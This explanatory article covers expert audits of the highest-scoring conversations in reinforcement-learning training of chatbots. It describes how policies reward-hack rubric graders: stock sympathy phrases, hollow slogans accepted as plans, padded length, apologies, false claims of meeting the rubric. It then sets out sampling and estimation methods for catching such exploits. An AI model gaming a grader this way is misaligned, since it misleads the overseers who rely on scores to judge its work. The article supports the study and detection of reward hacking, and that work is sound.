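# Expert human audits of top-scoring AI conversations

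## How an expert audit of top-scoring conversations works

An expert audit of top-scoring conversations checks the training of conversational AI. During training, an automated grader scores far more conversations than people could read. Clinicians or other qualified experts read a sample, mostly of the highest-scoring conversations, and auditors compare the experts' judgments with the grader's. The audit focuses on high scores because the model's best work and its most successful exploits of the grader's mistakes both get similarly high scores.

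### How a model learns from whole conversations

The language model being trained, called the policy, writes the assistant's side of each conversation, and a second language model usually plays the user. *EmoLLM* (2026), a training method for emotional support, describes a typical episode. It starts with a short scenario and an opening message, and the policy and the simulated user take turns until a stopping condition or a turn limit ends the exchange. The policy then receives a reward based on the emotional course of the whole conversation.

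Developers then use the reward to train the policy. In the procedure in *MIMESIS* (2026), they generate a group of complete conversations on the same task, score each one and compare its score with the rest of the group. The Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) algorithm makes replies from above-average conversations more likely and replies from below-average conversations less likely. The user's turns serve only as context. Over many rounds, the policy drifts toward whatever the grader scores highly.

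For a mathematics problem, a program can check the answer. No program can check a talk about grief, so developers rely on a grader, which is either a language model or a learned reward model. The grader often applies a rubric, a list of written criteria with weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual arithmetic. For each criterion $k$ with weight $w_k$, the grader decides whether the criterion holds ($g_k = 1$) or does not ($g_k = 0$), and the reward is

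$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Desirable features earn credit when present, undesirable ones when absent, and $R$ always lies between 0 and 1.

Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DOCTOR-R1*, built a fuller version for medical consultations. The policy, the simulated patient and the grader all started from the same small open model, Qwen3-8B. The grader rated every turn on eight dimensions from −5 to +5. The reward was a weighted sum of these ratings, with a weight of 1.0 for safety, reasoning and medical accuracy and 0.5 for empathy, but any negative safety rating gave the turn the lowest possible reward. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for managing emotions in dialogue, points out that a single score at the end cannot show which turn helped and which did harm. Scoring each turn eases this problem.

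### Why wellbeing is hard to score

At the end of each consultation, Lai and colleagues could also compare the policy's diagnosis with the correct one. Developers of companion or support chatbots have no correct answer to compare against. They want a conversation to benefit its user, but they cannot observe that benefit directly. *Echo-N1* (2025), a companionship model, uses a common substitute. Its reward adds an "Empathy Reward" to a score for human-like style, and both come from reward models that read the text.

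A conversation's effects on the user weeks later may be quite different from its immediate ones. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of one model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions about 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. The warm versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation but made no discernible difference to their emotional or social health over the month. A grader that reads one transcript has evidence of the warmth and perhaps of the better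 mood, but not of any later effects.

Some effects of AI conversations never appear in a transcript. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot platform Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained social use was associated with lower wellbeing, mainly through less time with other people in person. The study is observational, most participants did not return and the associations are small, so it does not establish that the chatbots caused the lower wellbeing. It does show that a developer checking for such effects would have to look at users' lives outside the chat.

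Real benefit can be just as invisible in the text. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports on a single session with a chatbot that helps people reframe their beliefs about a breakup. Among the 173 people who answered a questionnaire a month later, distress had fallen by an average of 9.84 points in the chatbot group and 7.26 in the control group.

Asking users for a rating at the end does not solve the problem either. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude for signs that it could distort people's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They mostly measured the potential for such harm, because transcripts often don't show what the user values or did next. In separate data from users who had submitted feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received thumbs-up ratings at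 a higher rate than the baseline.

These limits also apply to the audit, since experts read the same transcripts as the grader. A clinician can notice that a reply passed over a hint of self-harm, or that eight turns of comfort made no progress, but she can't see whether the user slept better the following month. Her rating is a better-informed proxy for benefit. Auditors who treat it as a direct measure repeat the grader's mistake, with a method that costs more.

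### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means exploiting the grader's errors to raise the score instead of increasing benefit. Suppose a user writes that she has been sleeping badly and has stopped seeing friends since her separation. The rubric has three criteria: the assistant shows empathy in every reply (weight 5), it helps the user settle on a practical next step (weight 3), and it gives unsafe advice (weight −4).

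In one conversation the chatbot opens warmly, asks the user what her evenings are like and ends with a plan for her to ring a particular friend on Sunday. Two of its replies are plain questions, so the grader withholds the empathy credit, and the score is (3 + 4)/12, or 0.58. In another conversation every reply begins "I'm so sorry, that sounds incredibly hard", and little else happens. The grader counts the phrase as empathy and awards (5 + 4)/12, or 0.75. GRPO therefore makes the phrase more common. Later, some conversations also close with "we'll find a way through this together", which the grader accepts as a practical next step, and the score reaches 1.0. This can happen without the chatbot intending to cheat. The result is an overrated conversation, which the grader scores high but expert reviewers find poor or harmful.

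*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes dialogue models that were trained against a small language-model judge and exploited it with very long replies, repeated affirmations and excessive politeness. After the researchers added a reward based on length, other exploits appeared. All of the exploits worked less well on a much stronger judge, which the researchers had not used for training because it was expensive and rate-limited.

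Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* connects the pattern to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Under enough optimization, performance on the true objective first improves and then deteriorates while the training score keeps rising. Developers who watch only the training score cannot see the turning point.

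### From the logs to the next checkpoint

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published standard protocol for expert audits of top-scoring conversations. The closest published work is a review by Lai and colleagues, who read high-reward consultations by hand throughout training. Much of the other evidence is indirect, because researchers used stronger AI models in place of experts, graded single answers instead of conversations, or tested only one assumption of the method. The procedures from these studies can still be combined into a workable sequence.

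An audit begins with the logs, where developers store every training conversation with its score, the grader's verdict on each criterion, and the checkpoint (the saved version of the policy) that produced it. Auditors later use the verdicts on individual criteria because they can't tell from a total of 0.97 where the grader went wrong.

The auditors sample conversations from the logs and oversample the high-reward tail, the small share with the highest scores (for example, the top 1%). They also include some conversations with middling and low scores, both for comparison and so that reviewers can't assume every conversation scored well. They record each conversation's inclusion probability, which is its chance of being selected for the sample.

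The auditors then remove the scores, because a reviewer who knows that a conversation earned 0.97 has a reason to look for its strengths. At least two experts rate each conversation independently before discussing it, since a rating influenced by a colleague adds little new information.

It helps to ask each expert for two judgments, one that follows the grader's rubric and one of overall quality without it. Mahmoud and colleagues separate the two with AI judges. The grader made a mistake if a careful judge applying the same rubric refuses credit that the grader gave. If the careful judge agrees that the answer meets the criteria but it is still bad, the rubric is incomplete. An overall judgment can reveal damage that no criterion covers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the reward for clinical consultation rose during training, yet two AI judges without the rubric preferred the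 untrained model's answers, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all.

Once the ratings are in, the auditors compare them with the grader's scores, pick out the overrated conversations and sort them by cause, because different causes need different fixes. In the invented chatbot example, the grader scored a slogan as a plan, which calls for a better grader or clearer instructions to it. The rubric also required empathy in every reply, which penalised useful questions, so the developers need to rewrite that criterion. Conversations with simulated users can also go wrong on the user's side. Lai and colleagues automatically discarded 13.82% of their simulated dialogues because the "patient" did not stay in role. Some cases will reflect honest disagreement among the experts, which is not evidence against the grader.

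After the repair, training resumes and the auditors draw a new sample at a later checkpoint, because the policy has changed and may now exploit errors that no earlier conversation did. Automated checks can run often. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their training grader with stronger judges every 25 training iterations, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a similar comparison every 20 steps. People cannot work at that pace, and *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls dense human feedback throughout training infeasible. Two of its authors instead scored responses from 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps, and their scores differed from those of an automated reference judge by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that the reference judge is reliable in general, but a random check of this size could easily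 miss a fault that occurs only among the top 1% of scores.

### Three questions an audit can answer

Auditors may want to know whether a particular fault exists, how common it is, or whether the grader is still reliable at the top of its range. Each question needs a different sample, and a sample that suits one can give a misleading answer to another.

A few clear cases are enough to show that a fault exists, and the auditors may search for them wherever they expect to find them. If they find the policy giving stock sympathy instead of help, the developers have something to fix, regardless of how often it happens. Finding no cases proves much less, because the fault may be rare or the auditors may have missed it.

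A targeted audit cannot show how common a fault is overall. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI agents take planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, illustrates this. Two AI judges agreed on 93.6% of runs about whether the agent had hacked its reward. Human annotators then labelled 31 runs without seeing the judges' verdicts. The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult runs, especially those on which the judges disagreed. After they excluded unclear labels, each judge matched the humans in 19 of 25 cases, or 76%. *BAITBENCH* explicitly presents this figure as the result of a targeted audit, not as an unbiased estimate of the judges' accuracy. Similarly, if reviewers find hollow comfort in 20 of 100 top-scoring conversations, they cannot assume that a fifth of all conversations have this fault. To estimate the overall rate, they have to account for each conversation's probability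 of being selected.

Whether a grader's top scores can be trusted depends on whether it ranks those conversations correctly. A grader may separate terrible conversations from decent ones very well and still be unable to tell a good one from an excellent one, or from one that only looks good. These distinctions matter most late in training, because GRPO compares conversations within a group and most of them now score well. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a policy whose eight responses all received full rubric credit in 41.2% of prompt groups, so the rubric score could no longer be used to rank them. The same policy increasingly claimed that its responses satisfied the rubric, even when the requested derivation was missing, and the judge could reward those responses highly.

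Auditors test the ranking by checking whether expert ratings rise with the score among the top-scoring conversations. If they no longer do, there is no reason to expect more training on that score to bring more benefit. Auditors can also take a second sample from a later checkpoint to see whether the gap between expert ratings and grader scores has grown. A gap at a single checkpoint may only mean that the experts are stricter than the grader. Constant strictness doesn't make the gap grow between checkpoints, provided that the experts keep the same standard and the mix of tasks stays the same.

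## Why a grader's errors gather among its highest scores

Even a grader with no systematic bias overrates most of the conversations at the top of its ranking. To see why, write a conversation's score $S$ as the sum of its benefit $B$ and the grader's error $E$:

$$S = B + E$$

A conversation can get a very high score because it helped the user a lot, because the grader was too generous, or both. Selecting the highest-scoring conversations therefore also favors those the grader overrated, even if the grader's errors average zero over all conversations.

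### How much of a high score is error

Suppose benefit and error are independent and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The top 1% of scores then start at 3.29 and average 3.77. Benefit and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that average, about 1.88.

These conversations are overrated, but they are still good. Their average benefit of 1.88 is higher than the benefit of about 97% of all conversations, and only one in 200 of the top 1% did less good than the average conversation. But the errors make developers miss better conversations. If developers could select on benefit directly, their top 1% would average 2.67.

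Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent normal errors. When benefit and error both average zero, it reads

$$\mathbb{E}[B \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

where $\sigma_B^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$ are the variances of benefit and error. If the errors have four times the variance of benefit, only a fifth of a high score is benefit. But the fraction never reaches zero, so expected benefit keeps rising with the score however noisy the grader is. Noise of this kind makes training inefficient, not harmful.

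In the example, the correlation between score and benefit is 0.71 across all conversations but only 0.30 within the top 1%, where the scores hardly differ. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that this correlation shrinks towards zero as the cut-off rises, even while benefit continues to grow, and calls this the benign form of Goodhart's law. A weak correlation between expert ratings and scores among the top-scoring conversations is therefore not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking. Auditors also need to know whether these conversations are better than those in the middle of the score range.

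Majka and El-Mhamdi also let benefit and error depend on each other, with covariance $c$. The fraction in the rule becomes $(\sigma_B^2 + c)/(\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_E^2 + 2c)$, which is negative only if score and benefit are negatively correlated over all conversations. So if benefit and error are jointly normal, a grader that is useful overall cannot become harmful among the highest scores. For that to happen, errors must have a different distribution from benefit, or training must change which conversations the policy produces.

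### Errors with heavier tails than benefit

A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values far more often than a normal one. Formally, the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential, so that $e^{tx}\Pr(E > x)$ grows without limit for every $t > 0$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if errors are independent of benefit and have a sufficiently heavier tail, then

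$$\lim_{s \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[B \mid S \ge s] = \mathbb{E}[B]$$

The conversations with the most extreme scores are no better than average. A huge score is more likely to come from one enormous error than from a large benefit and a large error together.

The usual penalty on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence during training does not prevent this. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Kwa and colleagues show that when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence by occasionally producing outputs that the grader vastly overrates, while being no more useful than the starting model. Picking the best of several samples seems less vulnerable. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that this method avoids the severe version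 of the problem for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

If average benefit only returns to where it started, the training is wasted but users are no worse off than before. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of Goodhart's law and use "strong" for cases where more optimization does damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a strong case in which errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest where benefit is smallest, so average benefit falls to its minimum as the cut-off rises. A grader of supportive conversations would behave this way if it inflated scores most for the conversations that helped least.

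There is little evidence so far that real graders have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues had an open reward model score 16,000 texts from a chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. Rubric scores cannot be heavy-tailed in the formal sense because they stop at 1. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) adapts the idea to such graders by calling a tail "heavy" when many responses score near the maximum, as they often do late in training.

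Light tails are no guarantee either, because errors may depend on benefit in other ways. Kwa and colleagues imagine a grader that is exact for conversations more than one standard deviation from average and adds normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest. Its errors average zero at every level of benefit. Yet nearly every score in its top 1%, which starts at about 4.5, belongs to a conversation within one standard deviation of average. The average benefit in this group is only about 0.34, and almost a quarter of its conversations are worse than average. The best 1% of conversations receive accurate scores of around 2.7, so they fall below the cutoff.

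Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found something similar in current reward models. They studied best-of-n sampling, in which a model generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. Across six reward models, correct answers had the higher average score, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. If both sets of scores are normal, with means $\mu_c > \mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

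$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

With means one point apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, this happens at about 260 answers. Choosing the highest score helps when there are far fewer answers than that, but the winner is increasingly likely to be wrong as the number grows far beyond it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the example of a long answer with many steps of reasoning that scored at the 99.8th percentile even though it was wrong and ignored the required format. Conversations about grief or loneliness have no answer key, and Yano and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future research.

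### Training that moves towards the errors

In all these examples, the pool of responses stays fixed and somebody picks the highest-scoring ones. Training changes the pool, so an error that was rare in the starting model can become common. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores. The policy apologised more and more until training collapsed.

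Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of this process in 2022. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. They used its "gold" preferences to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized policies against the proxies. They measured the distance from the starting model as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and the gold reward followed two simple curves:

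$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss, and their values differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The proxy's score keeps rising past both peaks. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$.

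Larger proxies trained on more comparisons gave better results, but a larger policy reached its peak at almost the same distance as a smaller one. Independent noise cannot explain the fall, because under the earlier rule benefit always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) divides the reward into a true part and a spurious part. The two may be correlated in the preference data but not later, and optimization then favours responses that score highly only on the spurious part. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that error and benefit are not independent, because the reward models they examined looked light-tailed.

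These experiments tested an assumption behind expert audits rather than an audit itself. GPT-3-generation models wrote the responses, which were single replies to instructions, and no person judged them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want.

Lambert describes another early experiment, which needed no gold model. Researchers split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimized a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. A second grader is an easy way to detect this problem, but it won't reveal a fault in the labels that both halves share.

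### What later work changed

Researchers have since found the same rise and fall in training methods that have no separate reward model acting as a grader. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to policies trained directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's judgments in place of gold reward.

The 2022 experiments also left open how far training can safely go with a given amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the maximum achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the grader and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, moving further from the starting model adds risk with no prospect of more gain. Extra data raises the maximum slowly.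 If every comparison is relevant to every prompt, the theory predicts that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 37%. The predicted dependence on data fitted well in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, but Aouad and colleagues have yet to test it with human preferences or actual policy training.

Much of this theory treats the grader's errors as random. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), for example, relates the damage from a proxy to its mean squared error, but assumes that proxy rewards are right on average and leaves systematic bias to later work. Expert readers are better placed to notice systematic bias, such as higher scores for stock phrases of sympathy, than random errors.

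The most direct argument for reading the top comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*. They convert scores to ranks, from 0 for the starting model's worst response to 1 for its best. If $q(u)$ is the true quality of the response that the grader places at rank $u$, the trained policy has an expected quality of

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\lambda}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\lambda}\, du}$$

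where a smaller $\lambda$ means a weaker KL penalty and therefore harder optimization. The exponential gives mistakes near the top far more weight than mistakes lower down. At $\lambda = 0.1$, 63% of what the trained policy writes is of the kind that used to score in the top tenth. If the grader ranks the best responses in reverse order, results collapse under strong optimization. If it ranks only the top tenth correctly and misjudges everything else, they still come close to the optimum.

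Zhang, Wang and colleagues then tested how well rubrics distinguish between strong responses. Rubrics that GPT-4.1 had written from the prompt alone agreed with GPT-4.1's own preferences on 66.2% of pairs of weaker responses but only 40.3% of pairs of stronger ones. Ties counted as disagreement, so 40.3% does not mean that the rubrics did worse than chance. Refining the rubrics with pairs of excellent responses raised agreement on the stronger pairs to as much as 49.2%. In health training, models trained with the unrefined rubrics peaked early and then declined, both in GPT-4.1's comparisons and on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with expert-written criteria. The refined rubrics delayed the decline. This supports the case for focusing on high scores, although the preferences came from an AI model, not a clinician.

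### Faults that do not collect at the top

Reading the top-scoring conversations works for finding faults that raise the score, but some harms don't affect the score. Suppose 2% of conversations leave their users more isolated a month later, and nothing in the transcripts shows this. The harm lowers the benefit but not the score, so the grader's error grows by the same amount. These conversations make up about 2% of the top 1%, as they do everywhere else, so oversampling high scores doesn't find more of them.

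Other missed faults occur in conversations with middling scores, because those conversations lost credit for a different reason. In the invented rubric for the separated user, a chatbot that asked two plain questions lost its empathy credit and scored 0.58. If it had also overlooked a hint of self-harm, a grader without a criterion for that would still have given it 0.58. The size of a scoring error is also a poor measure of how serious the fault is for the user.

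GRPO compares scores within a group, so the highest-scoring conversations overall are not always the ones that training reinforces most. On a difficult scenario where most attempts score 0.3, an exploit that scores 0.6 is strongly reinforced but falls far below the overall top 1%. On an easy scenario where every attempt scores 1.0, all the conversations enter the tail, but none affects training. Auditors can address this by also sampling conversations that scored far above the rest of their group.

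The grader's errors also gather among its lowest scores. In the example with normal distributions, the lowest 1% of scores contain an average error of −1.88, so those conversations were, on average, better than the grader judged them to be. Some may be good conversations that broke a badly written criterion. These become rarer in the logs as training teaches the policy to avoid them, which is a reason to read some low-scoring conversations from early checkpoints.

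## How to draw the sample and what it can estimate

How auditors choose conversations determines what they can infer about the rest of the log. If they read the 100 highest-scoring conversations, they can see what the grader rewards most. If they read a random 100 from the top 1%, they can also estimate how common a fault is within that 1%. To estimate anything about the whole log, they have to give every conversation some chance of being selected.

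| Design | What it finds | What it cannot estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The k highest scores | Exploits that earn the very highest scores | Any rate beyond those k conversations |
| Random draw from the top 1% | Common faults in the tail and their frequency | Anything about the other 99% |
| Score strata, with a random draw from each | Tail faults, plus common faults elsewhere | The overall rate with any precision, if most readings go to the tail |
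| Probability rising with score | Faults at high scores, without a sharp cut-off | The overall rate, if the probabilities are too uneven |
| Quotas by topic or cluster | Many different kinds of fault | How common they are, unless auditors draw at random within each group and weight the results |

The research on these designs comes from related tasks such as content moderation, benchmark scoring and financial auditing. The formulas also apply to training conversations because they depend only on how auditors select items, but the efficiency gains measured in those fields may not carry over.

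### Reading only the top of the log

In a strict top-k audit, the auditors sort the log by score and read the first k conversations. Each of those has an inclusion probability of 1, and every other conversation has 0. There is no sampling error, so the auditors know the fault rate among the k conversations exactly, apart from reviewers' mistakes. This is the quickest way to notice a crude exploit. If the 100 highest-scoring conversations all open with the same sentence of sympathy, a reviewer will see it within an hour.

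Ties are a practical problem for this design. Rubric scores stop at 1.0, and hundreds of conversations may reach that score late in training. If 700 do, the "top 100" depends on how the database orders equal scores, and all 100 could come from a single scenario. An exploit that reliably earns 0.97 would never appear in the sample, even if it were far more common than anything that earns 1.0.

A random draw from the top 1% avoids both problems. Suppose the top 1% contains 1,000 conversations, and the experts read a random 100 and find 20 overrated. The estimated rate is 20%, with a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, so the true rate in the top 1% is probably between about 12% and 28%. Before seeing any conversations, the auditors should fix the cut-off and decide which log the 1% comes from. The top 1% of an entire training run may come almost entirely from its last checkpoints. Drawing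 from each checkpoint separately prevents this.

Neither design shows whether top-scoring conversations are worse than ordinary ones. A fault rate of 20% among top-scoring conversations would be alarming if the rate among ordinary ones were 2%, but almost reassuring if it were 40%.

### Adding a sample from everything else

Suppose the whole log contains 100,000 conversations. Besides the 100 from the tail, the experts read 100 of the other 99,000 and judge 2 to be faulty, meaning poor or harmful. They have now found 22 faulty conversations out of 200, a raw rate of 11%.

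This figure is far too high for the log as a whole, because each conversation in the tail had 99 times the chance of selection of one outside it. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which two American statisticians published in 1952, corrects for such differences by dividing each finding by its inclusion probability:

$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if conversation $i$ is faulty and 0 otherwise, $\pi_i$ is its inclusion probability, and $\hat{T}$ is the estimated number of faulty conversations in the log. A faulty conversation adds $1/\pi_i$ to the estimate when it is sampled, which happens with probability $\pi_i$, so it adds 1 on average. The estimator is therefore unbiased as long as every conversation has a nonzero inclusion probability.

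Each conversation from the tail had a 1-in-10 chance of selection and stands for 10. Each of the others had a 1-in-990 chance and stands for 990. The estimate is

$$20 \times 10 + 2 \times 990 = 2{,}180$$

faulty conversations, or 2.2% of the log.

Auditors can calculate the uncertainty from the same figures. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the variance for a random sample from each stratum, or band of scores. For a total rather than a rate, it is

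$$\text{Var}(\hat{T}) = \sum_h N_h^2\left(1-\frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)\frac{s_h^2}{n_h}$$

where stratum $h$ contains $N_h$ conversations, the experts read $n_h$ of them, and $s_h^2$ is the variance of the verdicts. The tail contributes a standard error of only 38 conversations. The rest of the log contributes about 1,390, which is therefore also the standard error of the total.

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the two faulty conversations found outside the tail, so the audit's estimate for the tail is much more precise than its estimate for the whole log. The estimate for the whole log would have been 1,190 if the experts had found one faulty conversation outside the tail, and 3,170 if they had found three. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, would begin below zero. An exact binomial interval for 2 cases in 100 runs from 0.24% to 7.0%, which corresponds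 to about 240 to 7,000 faulty conversations outside the tail.

A single mistaken verdict outside the tail matters just as much. If reviewers wrongly judge 1% of sound conversations faulty, they will make about one false finding in those 100 readings, which becomes 990 after weighting. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arithmetic for content on the image-sharing platform Pinterest. When only 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the apparent violations false. When an estimate jumps unexpectedly, the Pinterest team has specialists re-check the findings that affect it most. Auditors of conversations could do the same, but they should also have someone re-read a few conversations that passed, because re-checking only the faulty ones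 can lower the estimate but not raise it.

#### Dividing the readings between the tail and the rest

A simple random sample of 200 conversations would have estimated the overall rate better, with a standard error of about 1,030 conversations, but it would have included only about two from the tail. Neyman allocation divides the 200 readings between the two strata most precisely, giving each a share in proportion to $N_h s_h$. Here it would assign 6 readings to the tail and 194 to the rest, and the standard error would still be about 1,010. To reduce it to 300, the experts would have to read about 2,100 conversations from outside the tail.

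Choi and colleagues used a simulation to measure how much dividing labels equally among confidence bands worsens an accuracy estimate. They took GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, sorted them into bands by the model's stated confidence and hid the correct answers. Then they repeatedly drew samples and estimated the model's accuracy. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when each band received about the same number of labels, and 2.46 when each band received labels in proportion to its size. With perfect knowledge of the best allocation, the error was still 2.41 points.

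Auditors don't know the variances in advance. They can estimate them with a small pilot audit, but the benefit may be slight. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated human audits of AI agents' work and compared each design's variance with that of the best possible allocation. The variance was 7.7% higher when every item had an equal chance of being audited. When the probabilities came from a pilot, it was 7.6% higher with 20,000 items and 1.8% higher with 500,000.

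The equal split is still reasonable for an audit of top-scoring conversations, because the audit is mainly meant to check the top and compare it with the rest. In the worked case, the fault rate is 18 percentage points higher in the tail, with a standard error of 4.1 points. That is strong evidence that something is wrong with the highest scores, although the total number of faulty conversations remains very uncertain. To learn whether quality still rises with score inside the tail, auditors can split it into narrower bands and draw from each.

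#### Why the draw has to be random

Conversations can be sorted by a grader's score even if the auditors don't trust the grader, because the score only determines which stratum a conversation belongs to. The estimate is valid because conversations are selected at random within each stratum. A poor grader makes the strata less useful but doesn't make the estimate wrong. Choi and colleagues make this point about confidence. Several of the models they tested were badly overconfident, yet the estimates of accuracy had almost no bias.

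Without random selection, auditors can learn very little about the unread conversations. Choi and colleagues give bounds for this situation that assume only that each unread item is either right or wrong. In the worked case, 22 conversations are known to be faulty and 99,800 remain unread, so the true number of faulty conversations is between 22 and 99,822, and any more precise estimate depends on drawing the sample at random.

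Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, criticises the common practice in clinical evaluation of comparing an AI judge with experts on a convenience sample and then replacing the experts with the judge. Kim instead proposes having the judge rate everything and experts rate a subsample drawn with known probabilities. The judge's ratings can make the estimate more precise, and the estimate stays valid even if those ratings predict the experts' badly, because the researchers control how the subsample is selected.

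An audit can review every output in one group and a random sample of the others. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, asked whether language models could reproduce published software fixes, and checked an automatic scorer meant to recognise such cases. Two of them reviewed every output that the scorer had flagged or that overlapped most with the published fix, and gave each a weight of 1. They also reviewed a random 20 of the remaining 61, each with a weight of 3.05 (61/20). They still could not establish that the scorer caught enough of the real cases. Auditors of conversations could likewise read all ten of the top-scoring conversations and a random sample from the rest of the tail.

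### Letting the chance of selection rise with the score

Strata treat a conversation just below the cut-off very differently from one just above it. Auditors can instead let the inclusion probability rise smoothly. Dobi and colleagues do this at Pinterest to estimate what share of each day's views go to content that breaks the platform's rules. Each item receives a sampling weight

$$w = C^{\nu}(s^{\gamma} + \varepsilon)$$

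where $C$ is its number of views and $s$ is a risk score from another model. The exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps every item within reach. For training conversations, which have no view count, $s$ could be the grader's score and the first factor would drop out.

A program can draw this sample while the log is still growing. For each item with weight $w$, it generates a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 and calculates $-\log(U)/w$. It keeps the $m$ items with the smallest results. If $\tau$ is the largest result it keeps, an item's inclusion probability is approximately $1 - e^{-w\tau}$. The auditors have to store $\tau$ and the weights with the sample to calculate these probabilities.

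Over a year of use in three policy areas, samples that took account of risk contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. Dobi and colleagues also tested different values of the exponent $\gamma$ on an artificial population in which 0.5% of items were violations. Moving from $\gamma = 0$ to $\gamma = 1$ nearly quadrupled the share of violations in the sample and narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. At $\gamma = 4$, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at $\gamma = 1$ because a few items with tiny inclusion probabilities had such large weights that they dominated the estimate.

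The effective sample size gives an early warning of this problem. If reading $i$ has weight $a_i = 1/\pi_i$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

which is roughly the number of equally weighted readings that would give the same precision. At $\gamma = 4$, Pinterest's 10,000 simulated readings had an effective size of about 100. In the worked case, the 200 readings count as about 102 for the purpose of estimating the overall rate.

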